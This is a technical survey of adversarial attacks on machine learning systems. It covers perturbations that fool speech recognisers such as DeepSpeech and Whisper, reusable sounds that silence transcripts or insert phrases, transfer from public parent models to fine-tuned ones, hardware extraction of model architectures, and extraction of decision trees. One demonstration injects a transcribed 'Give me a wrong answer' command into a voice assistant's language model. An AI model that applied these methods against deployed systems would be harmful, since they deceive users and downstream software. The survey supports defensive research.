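The two DeepSpeech studies compare as follows.

| | Taori and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
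| Access | Output scores | Architecture and all weights |
| Test clips | 100 from Common Voice | 100 from Common Voice |
| Targets | One per clip, two random common words | Ten per clip, whole phrases |
| Gradient | Estimated at 100 samples per step, near the end only | Exact, for every sample at every step |
| Limit on the search | 3,000 rounds | 5,000 steps |
| Exact matches | 35% | 100% |
| Correlation with the original clip | 94.6% | Over 99.9% |
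| Mean distortion | Not reported in decibels | −31 decibels |

Taori's team used shorter target phrases, which are easier to produce. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character added about 0.1 decibels of distortion. Taori's team also set DeepSpeech to use the greedy decoder, which is easier to attack.

If the perturbation is unrelated to the recording, a correlation of 94.6% means that the perturbation has about 12% of the recording's power, while 99.9% means about 0.2%. The attackers with the weights therefore got better results with a perturbation at least 50 times weaker. The later black-box method that reached 98% shows that a better search can make up much of the difference in success without the weights. The clearest advantages of having the weights are that the attack needs few resources and the perturbation is quiet.

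### Playing the sound through the air

Carlini and Wagner's attack worked when they fed their adversarial examples to DeepSpeech as files, but failed when they played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone. A little random noise also spoiled an example, although it left the transcripts of ordinary recordings unchanged. Perturbations had to be about 10 decibels louder to survive such noise and about 15 decibels louder to survive MP3 compression. So the attack threatened services that accept uploaded files, but not a smart speaker across the room.

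Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, got DeepSpeech to accept examples played over the air later the same year. They simulated what happens to a sound between loudspeaker and microphone, and included this in the calculation of the gradient. Their simulation had three parts:

- They limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which ordinary equipment reproduces well.
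- They added the echoes of many different rooms, using 615 recordings of how real rooms respond to a brief sound.
- They added random background noise.

Echoes are simple to calculate in principle. If a room returns a half-strength copy of every sound one sample later, the samples 4, 2, 0 become 4, 2 + 2, 0 + 1, or 4, 4, 1. The attacker can run the gradient back through this sum. At each step, the researchers averaged the loss over a random selection of rooms so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on any one room's echo. An attacker without the weights would have to estimate the gradient separately for each room, which multiplies an already large number of queries.

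The researchers hid three phrases, including "open the door", in two four-second clips of music. All six combinations worked every time in ten plays through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and again over FM radio. No participant in a listening test heard the hidden phrases, but the perturbations were much louder than before. The best had an SNR of 13.4 decibels. The worst, "ok google" in a Bach cello suite, had 0.2, which means the added noise was about as powerful as the music. Two clips and three phrases are also a small sample. Testing one combination took more than 18 hours in a quiet room, because the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each.

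Other researchers worked on making the perturbation harder to hear. A loud tone makes it difficult to notice quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, and MP3 files save space by leaving out the sounds that this effect hides. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used the same hearing thresholds to place the perturbation where listeners were less likely to notice it. The attack on Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, succeeded in up to 98% of cases. Computing it for a ten-second file took less than two minutes on an ordinary Intel processor.

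Listeners who transcribed the altered files understood the original words as well as before and couldn't make out the hidden ones. This is better evidence than a decibel figure, which gives little indication of where in the sound the perturbation lies. But Schönherr and colleagues also fed their files directly to the recogniser.

A perturbation just below the threshold of hearing is easily lost in a noisy room, so it is hard to make one that is both inaudible and robust. Zheng's team cites a study that tried to do both against Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser, and succeeded in 50% of cases. That study used simulated rooms, not real ones.

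Robustness alone improved quickly. *Imperio* (2019) prepared its examples using only simulated rooms, and they worked in real rooms the attacker knew nothing about, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. They were more robust than examples prepared with measurements of actual rooms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites another attack that worked from up to 6 metres away, and Zheng's team gives its success rate as 90%.

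### Whisper and reusable sounds

All these attacks need a new calculation for every recording. An attacker can't do this calculation in advance for a live conversation, because they don't know what people will say. More recent attacks use a single sound, prepared in advance, that works on almost any speech. Many of them target Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, whose weights are public.

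Whisper works differently from DeepSpeech. An encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a list of features. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, using the features and the tokens it has already written, until it produces a special end marker. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of speech, so it copes well with accents and background noise. But *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), summarising earlier work, calls it highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

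In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a short sound that makes Whisper produce the end marker straight away, so that the transcript is empty whatever the speaker says afterwards. The sound resembles faint static. It lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and its samples stay within 2% of the maximum volume.

To find the sound, the researchers placed it in front of many recordings and used the gradient to raise the probability of the end marker on all of them together. Their training set had 2,864 clips. With the weights, one pass through the set takes 2,864 backward calculations. Without them, estimating the gradient by naive differencing would take 10,241 queries per clip, or about 29 million per pass.

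A sound prepared separately for each of eight Whisper models, the largest with 769 million parameters, silenced that model on over 97% of recordings from outside the training set. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The sounds also silenced the models on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and another speech collection, in 92% to 100% of cases.

The attack failed mostly on long recordings. With the multilingual medium model, the transcripts of these recordings averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the recordings that the sound silenced. The sound still cut the longer transcripts to 25 words on average. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly Whisper's first output token depended on each part of the recording. When the attack succeeded on the medium model, the token's sensitivity was 3,371 to the added sound and 143 to the speech. When it failed, the token was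 more sensitive to the speech, at 314 for the sound and 803 for the speech.

The sounds were less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English instead of transcribing it. The smallest model still produced no text in over 94% of cases, but the medium model did so in only 10.5% of cases for French and 50.7% for German. A platform that screens video transcripts for hate speech could miss a video that contains such a sound. People could also use the sounds to keep their private conversations from being transcribed automatically.

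Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, made the sound harder to notice. It still worked on two small English-only models at a quarter of the original volume, and they could shorten it to about 0.4 seconds. It worked best at the very start of the recording. They also tried a looser goal that let the end marker come a few tokens late, but the results were mixed, and training didn't settle on a solution for the larger model. A sound made for one model had no effect on the other.

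*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, October 2026) describes attacks that change what a recogniser writes instead of just silencing it. They use sounds of about one second, prepared for 13 recognisers, including Whisper's large models. Some of the sounds insert a phrase at the start of the transcript and leave the rest mostly intact. Others replace the whole transcript with a sentence the attacker chose, by making the recogniser write that sentence and then the end marker.

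The table gives the success rates of the reusable sounds on Whisper's multilingual models. Both studies used test recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

| Whisper model | Silencing (Raina and colleagues) | Inserting a phrase (Liu and colleagues) | Replacing the transcript (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| Base | 99.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
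| Small | 98.7% | 92.1% | 99.6% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Large v3 | Not tested | 92.6% | 83.9% |
| Large v3 turbo | Not tested | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The largest model is somewhat more resistant, but not enough to protect it. A third type of sound garbles the transcript. It raised the word error rate to about 100% on the Whisper models, the same as for an empty transcript, and to 181% on one recogniser from Meta.

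Liu's team also played the sounds through a loudspeaker, after training them with simulated echoes and noise much as Yakura and Sakuma did. The team shaped the sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Across the models and places tested, inserting a phrase worked 91.5% of the time and replacing the transcript 89.5%. In a car travelling at 40 to 50 miles per hour, success rates fell to 73–83%. The attack also worked on five people talking freely, including non-native speakers whose voices weren't in the training data.

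The attack was somewhat easier in the indoor tests because the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 centimetres from the recording laptop. The sounds were also imperfectly disguised. Listeners rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds.

A false transcript can cause errors in other software that uses it. In one demonstration, a person asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played a sound that Whisper transcribed as "Give me a wrong answer". The assistant's language model answered Albuquerque. In another, an automatic summary included an inserted sentence about a cancelled meeting.

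Zoom was also transcribing the first conversation and didn't transcribe the inserted phrase. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the sound is inconspicuous. It may equally mean that a sound made with one recogniser's weights has little effect on another. They hadn't yet tested systematically whether their sounds work on closed commercial services.

A reusable sound can't be tailored to what a particular speaker is saying. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tailors its perturbations during live speech. The system transcribes the first few seconds and uses a language model to predict the next words. A small network then uses the recorded sound and the prediction to produce a perturbation for the following three seconds. This takes 0.6 seconds on average, which is fast enough to keep up with the speaker.

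Xie and colleagues tested the attack on Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that normally gets about 2% of words wrong. At the best setting, a perturbation with 1/100 of the speech's power raised the word error rate to 35.6%, about three times the previous best live attack's rate. The attack garbles the transcript but doesn't produce a chosen phrase. They used the recogniser's weights to train the small network, which could then produce perturbations without computing gradients.

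## Attacks when only the architecture or the parent model is known

The white-box attacks on DeepSpeech and Whisper used the target's own gradient. A grey-box attacker has to calculate the gradient on a surrogate and hope that the adversarial example transfers to the target. The chance of transfer depends largely on how closely the two models' gradients align.

### Gradient alignment

The score of the voice detector has the gradient (4, −6). Suppose an attacker doesn't know this and has trained a surrogate with the gradient (6, −3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the inner product of the two gradients:

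6·4 + (−3)·(−6) = 42

If the attacker moves the input a distance ε against the surrogate's gradient ĝ, the target's score changes by

−ε · (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖

where g is the target's gradient and ‖ĝ‖ is the length of the surrogate's, here √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.71. A step of 0.1 therefore lowers the target's score by 0.63. The slice (0.6, 0.5) starts with a score of 0.4, so the output changes to "no voice". With the real gradient, a step of the same length would lower the score by 0.72, which is only slightly more.

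Now suppose the surrogate learned from recordings of people speaking in noisy rooms, so it treats hiss as a sign of speech and has the gradient (6, 3). The inner product with the target's gradient is only 24 − 18 = 6, and a step of 0.1 lowers the target's score by 0.09. Making the sound quieter lowers the score, but removing hiss raises it and cancels most of the reduction. The attacker would need a step of 0.45 to change the output, while a white-box attacker needs about 0.06.

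Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this relation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for perturbations small enough that the model behaves almost linearly. The effect of a transferred attack equals the effect of a white-box attack with the same step length, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. The cosine is 0.87 for the surrogate with (6, −3) and 0.12 for the one with (6, 3).

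Real inputs have many more values. For the 16,000 samples in a second of sound, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.008 in magnitude, which helps explain why random noise has so little effect. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 is much better than chance, but the attacker would still need a perturbation about ten times as large as a white-box attacker's.

Demontis and colleagues found that a target model with a large gradient is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Simple surrogates also tend to work better than complex ones of the same kind. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that depend on its training data, and an attack that exploits one may not affect another model. As with a quantised copy, an attack is also more likely to transfer if it pushes the input well past the surrogate's decision boundary.

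The similarity between a surrogate's gradients and the target's only partly explains how well attacks transfer. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), the gradients of surrogate image classifiers suddenly became more similar to the targets' after 30 passes through the training data, just as transfer improved. Transfer peaked partway through training, but in many cases the gradients stayed about as similar afterwards. The smoothness of the surrogate's loss may also affect transfer.

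### When the attacker knows the architecture

An attacker who knows the target's architecture can train a surrogate with the same structure. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this helps. Its method, now usually called DeepSniffer, infers a network's layers from the memory traffic of the graphics processor that runs it. The attacker needs physical access to only one device, such as a car's computer, to be able to attack every device that runs the same model.

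The attacker records the traffic between the main processor, the graphics processor and its memory. The method uses only addresses, timing and amounts of data, so it works even if the data are encrypted. It has three steps:

1. **Identify the layers.** The graphics processor runs each layer as one or more small programs called kernels. The attacker notes how long each kernel takes and how much it reads and writes. These measurements alone misidentify about 30% of kernels, so the method also learns which layers usually follow each other. It does this with a CTC network, which turns a series of kernels into a series of layers much as DeepSpeech turns frames into letters.
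2. **Find the connections.** If a kernel reads from an address that an earlier kernel wrote to, its layer probably takes input from the earlier layer.
3. **Estimate the sizes.** The amount of data that a layer reads and writes limits how large it can be.

The main demonstration targeted ResNet-18, an image classifier. The method got the order of the layers right, except that it missed one normalisation layer and added a ReLU layer that wasn't there. Several combinations of layer sizes fitted the data, so the method produced a small group of similar architectures. The researchers emulated the recordings with a profiling tool instead of attaching a probe, and real recordings might be noisier. In a separate test, adding 30% random noise to the amounts of data raised the error rate for identifying layers from 0.08 to 0.16.

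They then used surrogates with the extracted architectures to make targeted adversarial examples for ResNet-18. Each example had to fool four surrogates at once, so that it relied less on the quirks of any one. The test used 1,000 photographs from ten categories.

| Surrogates | Success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Four networks of mixed types | 14.6% |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
| Four DenseNet networks | 25.5% |
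| Four other ResNet networks | 43% |
| Networks with the extracted architectures | 75.9% |

Without any of the target's weights, an attacker who knew only that the target was some kind of ResNet had a higher success rate, 43%, and knowing its layers raised the rate to 75.9%. This is strong evidence that knowing the architecture helps an attacker, but it comes from one target, and an attacker without suitable training data would probably do worse.

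*NeuroPlug* (2024) describes two other attacks for learning the architecture. Cache Telepathy uses the timing of a processor's cache to estimate how many multiplication routines a network calls. HuffDuff works out the size of a layer's filters from the smaller number of multiplications at the edge of an image. Often the attacker needs neither, because the owner has published the architecture, as Google did for its phone recogniser.

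### When the attacker knows the parent model

Many organisations build a speech recogniser by fine-tuning a public model such as Whisper, which means training it further on their own recordings. They then keep the new weights private. But fine-tuning often changes the parent model's weights only slightly, so the two models' gradients may stay similar. For example, if fine-tuning changed the voice detector's weights from (4, −6) to (4.5, −5.2), the cosine between the old and new gradients would be 0.99.

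Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested whether an attacker can exploit this. They fine-tuned four public recognisers separately in three languages, using about 30 hours of Common Voice recordings per language, to make 12 private models. Two of the parent models were versions of Whisper, and the other two, Wav2Vec2 XLSR and MMS-1B, were multilingual recognisers that use CTC.

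The simulated attacker used only the public parent and sent no queries to the private model. For each test recording, the attacker took 50 gradient steps to find a perturbation that would make the parent's transcript as wrong as possible. The signal-to-noise ratio had to be at least 27 decibels, so the perturbation had at most about 1/500 of the speech's power. The perturbation sounds like a faint, steady hiss that listeners may notice in pauses. The altered speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of intelligibility.

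The table shows each private model's word error rate (WER) before and after the attack.

| Parent model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% → 86.7% | 12.5% → 83.6% | 24.7% → 110.0% |
| Whisper large v3 turbo | 9.6% → 68.4% | 12.6% → 75.8% | 24.9% → 106.1% |
| Wav2Vec2 XLSR | 12.2% → 86.2% | 19.8% → 109.9% | 22.9% → 105.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% → 84.0% | 14.2% → 97.9% | 24.7% → 97.3% |

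The average rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Whisper often produced invented text, which is partly why some rates exceed 100%. Given a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, it produced a subtitle credit and a message thanking viewers for watching. Someone reading only the transcript might not notice the error. The CTC models more often broke words into meaningless fragments.

More fine-tuning gave little protection. Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper medium and Wav2Vec2 on up to 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament. The models became more accurate on ordinary speech, but increasing the training data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered their word error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. An organisation therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on a large private dataset will make its model different enough from the parent to resist these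 attacks.

The researchers describe the transferred attacks as nearly as strong as white-box attacks, but this is uncertain because they didn't run a white-box attack on the ordinary fine-tuned models. The closest comparison is the effect of the same perturbations on the public parents, for which the attacker had the exact gradient. The parents' average WER under attack was about 136%, so some of the effect was probably lost in transfer. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who just wants to make the transcript useless.

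The tests covered only attacks of that kind. The researchers didn't try to make a private model output a chosen phrase, and they supplied the altered recordings as files instead of playing them through a loudspeaker.

### Training the private model to resist its parent's attacks

Nafez and colleagues also developed a defence, called TransferBreaker. During fine-tuning, the private model is trained on recordings with perturbations made using the parent. In terms of the inner product, this makes the private model respond less to changes along the parent's gradient. Some perturbations combine the parent's gradient with the private model's own, to cover weaknesses that the two models share. The training objective also keeps the private model's internal representation of an altered recording close to the parent's representation of the original.

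The defence reduced the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbations made on the private model itself, reduced it only to 42.8%. The defence raised the private models' average WER on unaltered speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. It also made training slower, with one pass through the data for Whisper medium taking 5.2 hours instead of 0.42 on the same graphics card.

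An attacker who knows about the defence can improve on attacks that use the parent directly by applying the same defence to their own copy of the parent, using other public recordings, and computing gradients on the result. This surrogate has also learned to resist perturbations computed on the parent, so its gradient points towards weaknesses that the defence has left. Nafez and colleagues tested this on defended versions of Whisper medium and Wav2Vec2. The table gives averages for Polish and Portuguese, where the models' WER without an attack was about 17%.

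| What the attacker uses | WER of the defended models |
|---|---|
| The public parent | 25.9% |
| A surrogate trained with the same defence on other public speech | 44.6% |
| A surrogate trained with the same defence on the owner's data | 49.1% |
| The target's own weights | 57.8% |

Against the surrogate trained on other public speech, TransferBreaker was only slightly better than ordinary adversarial training, with an average WER of 43.1% compared with 45.0% when the researchers included MMS-1B. The defence is therefore most useful against attackers who use the public model unchanged, and much less useful against those who adapt to it.

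Keeping the weights secret also matters more for a defended model. Attacks using the target's own weights raised the WER by 32 percentage points more than attacks using the parent alone. They were also about 9 points more effective than attacks using a surrogate trained on the same data, which differed from the target only in the random choices made during training.

### Transfer between different kinds of recogniser

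Attacks often transfer less well between recognisers that companies have trained separately than between a parent and its fine-tuned child, which have the same architecture and similar weights. Xie and colleagues, whose system disrupts live speech, tested its perturbations on recognisers it hadn't trained against. Perturbations made for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, from about 2% to as much as 19%. Those made for HuBERT raised Wav2Vec 2.0's error rate to at most 12%.

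The same method had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper, which normally had a WER of about 4%. The researchers tried four kinds of perturbation with 12 different timings, and the highest WER was 5.3%. It made little difference whether they used Wav2Vec 2.0 or HuBERT as the surrogate, or whether they gave the system the true words instead of a language model's prediction. A single reusable perturbation also failed against Whisper, though it did transfer to HuBERT.

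Xie and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Whisper's decoder can use context to make up for a few damaged sounds.
- Whisper starts from a description of the sound's frequencies, while the two CTC models start from the waveform, so a perturbation that disturbs the CTC models' early layers may have no equivalent in Whisper.
- The perturbation covered only three seconds, and Whisper can use the clean speech on either side.

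But attacks built using Whisper can also work against CTC models. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that changes the features of speech instead of adding noise to the waveform. A neural network, WavLM, converts the recording into features that represent speech sounds. The attacker alters these features slightly using gradients from the small version of Whisper, and a vocoder turns the altered features into a new recording. This takes about ten seconds per recording on one graphics processor.

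Whisper small had a word error rate (WER) of 75.4% on the new recordings, and Whisper large had 53.0%. The recordings also raised the WER to 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on Wav2Vec2, although the attacker had used neither model. In the same tests, most attacks that added noise to the waveform transferred poorly to these two CTC models. People could still understand the altered speech, and volunteers transcribed it with a WER of only 5.5%.

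The way the attack changes the sound could explain much of the difference. Noise in a waveform may exploit details that matter only to one recogniser, while any recogniser has to distinguish speech sounds. WavLM also learned from unlabelled speech in a similar way to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, so its features may resemble theirs, which could make the attack transfer better to those two models than to others.

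The direction of transfer may also matter, because Whisper's huge and varied training data may make it harder to disrupt than the CTC models. The attacks differed too, since the feature attack changed the whole recording and took 50 gradient steps, while Xie's live system had to produce its perturbation in a single pass. A weaker attack on a harder target would probably transfer less.

None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations. A good test would be to reverse the feature attack, using a CTC model as the surrogate and Whisper as the target. Until someone runs that test, it would be unwise to assume that Whisper is safe from attacks made with CTC models in general.

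The attacks on fine-tuned models transferred well to both Whisper and CTC models, even though their perturbations were in the waveform and five times weaker than those of Xie's system. This result is easier to explain, because each target had inherited most of its weights from the surrogate, so the attack didn't have to transfer between architectures or between separately trained models.

### How much each kind of knowledge helps

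An attacker who knows the architecture knows what kind of surrogate to build, but still has to train it, which requires suitable data and can be very expensive for a large model. Two models with the same architecture can also have different gradients. For example, the silencing sounds that Wong and Shen made for one small Whisper model had no effect on another. Knowing the architecture is therefore most useful when the attacker can also guess what data the owner used, or can find a public model of the same type.

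A leaked older version is probably much more useful to an attacker if the owner made the current model by training the old one further. The two models would then be related like a public parent and its fine-tuned child, and the tests with 1,000 hours of speech suggest that even a lot of extra training may leave them similar. If the owner trained the current model from new random weights, the old version would probably help less, though it would still reveal the architecture and how the old model responded to particular inputs.

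A public parent model can give an outsider a similar advantage without any leak. Mistral trained its leaked model, miqu, from Llama 2, so anyone who knew this could have downloaded Llama 2 and computed gradients on it to build attacks before the leak. How well those attacks would have worked on miqu is unknown, because the evidence from fine-tuned models comes from speech recognisers, not language models.

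An attacker who wants a particular wrong output gains more from the target's exact weights than one who only wants to disrupt a transcript, for whom the parent model may be enough. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that found that targeted attacks rarely transfer between speech recognisers. Such attacks may transfer better from a parent to a model fine-tuned from it, but the fine-tuning experiments didn't test this.

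## Reading the rules of a single decision tree

An attacker who obtains a decision tree can read its rules and use simple arithmetic to find the smallest change to the input that turns one output into another. Most of the attacks on speech recognisers rely on gradients instead.

### Rules and boxes

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a tree that tests income (in thousands of euros a year), the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) and years in the current job. The tree has four leaves. The path from the first test, called the root, to each leaf is an if-then rule:

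- If income is at least 30 and the debt ratio is at most 0.40, approve.
- If income is at least 30 and the debt ratio is above 0.40, refuse.
- If income is below 30 and the applicant has at least 5 years in the job, approve.
- If income is below 30 and the applicant has less than 5 years in the job, refuse.

Each rule also describes a region of possible inputs. The three features form a three-dimensional space, and each test cuts it at a right angle to one axis, so each leaf corresponds to a box. The box for the first rule contains incomes from 30 upwards, debt ratios from 0 to 0.40 and any number of years. The boxes don't overlap or leave gaps, so every applicant falls into exactly one.

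Anyone who has these rules can read the bank's entire decision logic. Carlini and Wagner had all of DeepSpeech's weights, but their gradient steps were not guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation.

Reading a tree can also reveal oddities that its owner may have missed. An applicant with an income of 29.5, a debt ratio of 0.50 and six years in the job gets the loan. If they earn 30.5 and pay the same amount towards debts, their debt ratio falls only to 0.48 and they don't get the loan. Anyone who has seen the rules can tell that this applicant would do better to understate their income. An outsider who could only send queries would probably not think to test for this.

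### The nearest approving leaf

Take an applicant with an income of 29.2, a debt ratio of 0.35 and 2 years in the job, whom the bank refuses. Two leaves approve:

- The leaf for higher incomes requires an income of 30 and a debt ratio of at most 0.40. The debt ratio is already low enough, so the applicant needs 0.8 more income, or €800 a year.
- The leaf for lower incomes requires 5 years in the job. The applicant needs 3 more years.

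To compare €800 with three years, the attacker has to put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each change by the feature's range. If incomes run from €0 to €100,000 and time in a job from 0 to 40 years, the changes are 0.8% and 7.5% of their ranges. A more realistic scale would use how hard each change is for the applicant to make, or how likely the bank is to notice a false figure.

The same calculation works for any tree. If a leaf's box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ on feature i, an input with the value xᵢ has to move by

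Δᵢ = max(0, lᵢ − xᵢ, xᵢ − uᵢ)

which is zero if the value is already inside the box. If feature i costs wᵢ per unit to change, reaching the leaf costs

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_dΔ_d

where d is the number of features. The attacker computes this for every leaf with the desired output and picks the cheapest. The answer is exact, because every input with that output lies in one of these boxes, and the cheapest way into a box is to move each feature only as far as its edge (or just past it, if the edge belongs to the neighbouring box). This assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately.

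A tree with m leaves and d features needs at most m × d of these small calculations. With 318 leaves and 31 features, that is 9,858, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The method doesn't carry over directly to combinations of trees, because the boxes of different trees overlap.

Papernot and his co-authors published the first attack on decision trees in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. It is faster but less thorough. It starts at the leaf the input reaches, moves up to the test just above and searches that test's other branch for a leaf with a different output. If there is none, it moves up another step. Once it finds one, it changes the features tested on the way to that leaf. *ART decision tree classifier attack*, a programming notebook, works through a small example in which the attack has to change two of the four features.

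This attack doesn't search for the smallest change. For the refused loan applicant, it would move up one step to the test for years in the job, find the approving leaf on the other side and suggest three more years. It would never check the other branch, where €800 is enough.

Even so, the changes it found were small. In a test on images of handwritten digits, they averaged 1.05% by a measure that adds up the changes to all pixels, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on a neural network and two other types of model. This is probably because a tree tests only a few pixels on any one path, so the attack can leave the rest unchanged.

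Adversarial examples made on one tree worked less reliably against trees trained on other parts of the same data. The paper suggests that this is because trees have no gradient. Another possible reason is that the attack only just crosses a threshold in the first tree, and a second tree may put that threshold elsewhere or test a different pixel.

However, keeping a tree secret isn't enough to protect it. The tree in these tests misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made using a logistic regression model, the same kind of model as the voice detector. Their perturbations were about 11 times as large as those made by reading the tree, so the main benefit of having the tree was that an attacker could change the input much less.

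### Finding the rules through queries

An outsider who can send made-up applications can find a threshold by binary search. Suppose the attacker knows that incomes run from 0 to 100 and keeps the debt ratio at 0.35 and the job at 2 years. The bank approves an income of 50 and refuses 25, so the threshold lies between them. It approves 37.5, which rules out the upper half of that range. Every query halves the range, so the number needed for a precision of 0.1 is

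log₂(100 / 0.1) = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10

After ten queries the attacker knows that the threshold is between 29.98 and 30.08.

This search fails if the output is the same on both sides of the threshold. With a debt ratio of 0.50 and 2 years in the job, the bank refuses at every income, so the attacker sees no sign of the threshold at 30.

Tramèr and colleagues got round this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by using confidence values to tell the leaves apart. Suppose the bank also returns the estimated chance of repayment, and the four leaves, in the order of the rules above, give 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.20. The path-finding attack then works as follows:

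1. Send any input, such as the refused applicant, and note the value, 0.20.
2. Vary one feature at a time and search for the points where the value changes. It becomes 0.95 at an income of 30 and 0.90 at 5 years. Changing the debt ratio has no effect.
3. Do the same from each newly found leaf. From the leaf with 0.95, raising the debt ratio above 0.40 gives 0.30, which is the last leaf.
4. Stop when no new leaves turn up.

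The researchers also found a faster version of the attack for services that accept incomplete inputs. If an application leaves out the income, the tree stops at the first test that uses it and returns a value stored there. An attacker can start with an empty application and fill in one feature at a time, reading the tree from the top down.

They tested both versions on BigML, which hosted models and let their owners charge other users for predictions. They trained a tree with 26 leaves on German Credit, a public dataset about loan risk, and attacked it from a second account. The original version took 1,722 queries and about 17 minutes, and the faster one took 1,150 and under 11 minutes. Both recovered the tree's paths exactly. At one query per minute, 1,150 queries would take about 19 hours, and at one cent each they would cost $11.50.

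The researchers also downloaded eight public trees from BigML and attacked them on their own computer, using only the information the service would have returned. The table shows six of them. Where the copy and the original disagreed on some test inputs, it gives the percentage on which they agreed.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf values | Queries with complete inputs | Queries with incomplete inputs |
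|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 1,150 |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 1,788 |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 (92.45%) | 4,013 |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.20%) | 21,808 (99.70%) |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |

The attack works less well when leaves share the same value. The Steak Survey tree has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct values, so with complete inputs the attack missed many of the leaves. Rounding the confidence values makes shared values more common. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the faster attack on most of the trees that predict categories, though on two of them it still worked well until the researchers rounded to two decimals. Rounding confidence values didn't protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself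 identifies the leaf.

In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves. For m leaves and d numerical features with range b, finding every threshold to a precision of ε takes up to about

m² · d · log₂(b/ε)

queries. For the loan tree this is 4² × 3 × 10 = 480. The actual number would be much lower, because the formula assumes that every search finds as many thresholds as the tree has leaves.

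Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) note in *BarkBeetle* that few researchers have studied extracting trees since then, compared with the many who have worked on networks. One later method needs neither confidence values nor incomplete inputs. It takes more queries but is more accurate when several leaves have the same label.

Wang and colleagues attack decision trees that run on a chip in the attacker's possession. They briefly lower the chip's supply voltage as it carries out a particular test, so that it takes the wrong branch, and see how the output changes. Working upwards from the leaves lets them recover the tree with far fewer queries than path-finding needs.

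The attackers also learn when a path tests the same feature twice. If a path first requires an income of at least 20 and later one of at least 30, path-finding reveals only the requirement of 30. A copy without the redundant test makes the same decisions, but the repetition hints at what the training data looked like and how much the feature matters. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a Raspberry Pi board running a diabetes tree with 11 leaves. Lowering the voltage didn't always work, and the repeated attempts added about 1,900 queries. Someone with a leaked copy of the model file could read the same information directly.

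### Explanations that reveal thresholds

When a bank refuses an application, it may tell the applicant that an income of 30 would have been enough. That one application then reveals the threshold that took ten queries to find by binary search. The bank's answer is a counterfactual explanation, which describes the closest input that would have received a different decision.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to rebuild a whole tree from counterfactual explanations. The attacker queries the midpoint of the input space and gets back the nearest point with a different decision. The difference between the two points reveals at least one threshold. The attacker splits the space there and repeats the process in each part until every input within a part gets the same decision.

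On all the datasets tested, this produced a copy that always agreed with the original, and it took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. It also works on combinations of trees. But the number of queries can grow very quickly with the number of features the tree uses.

The method assumes that the service always gives the closest possible explanation and lets the attacker request the closest one within any chosen region, which is more than most applicants get. The researchers simulated such a service with an optimisation program. A bank that sends one explanation per real application reveals much less, although applicants could pool the explanations they receive. Khouna and colleagues point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require transparency, which makes it harder for model owners to prevent such attacks by withholding explanations.

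### What the leaves reveal about training data

The file that stores a tree often contains more than the tree needs to make decisions. BigML, for example, recorded how many training examples had followed each path. Suppose the bank's file includes these counts for past borrowers with incomes below 30:

| Years in the job | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 90 | 10 |
| Less than 5 | 20 | 80 |

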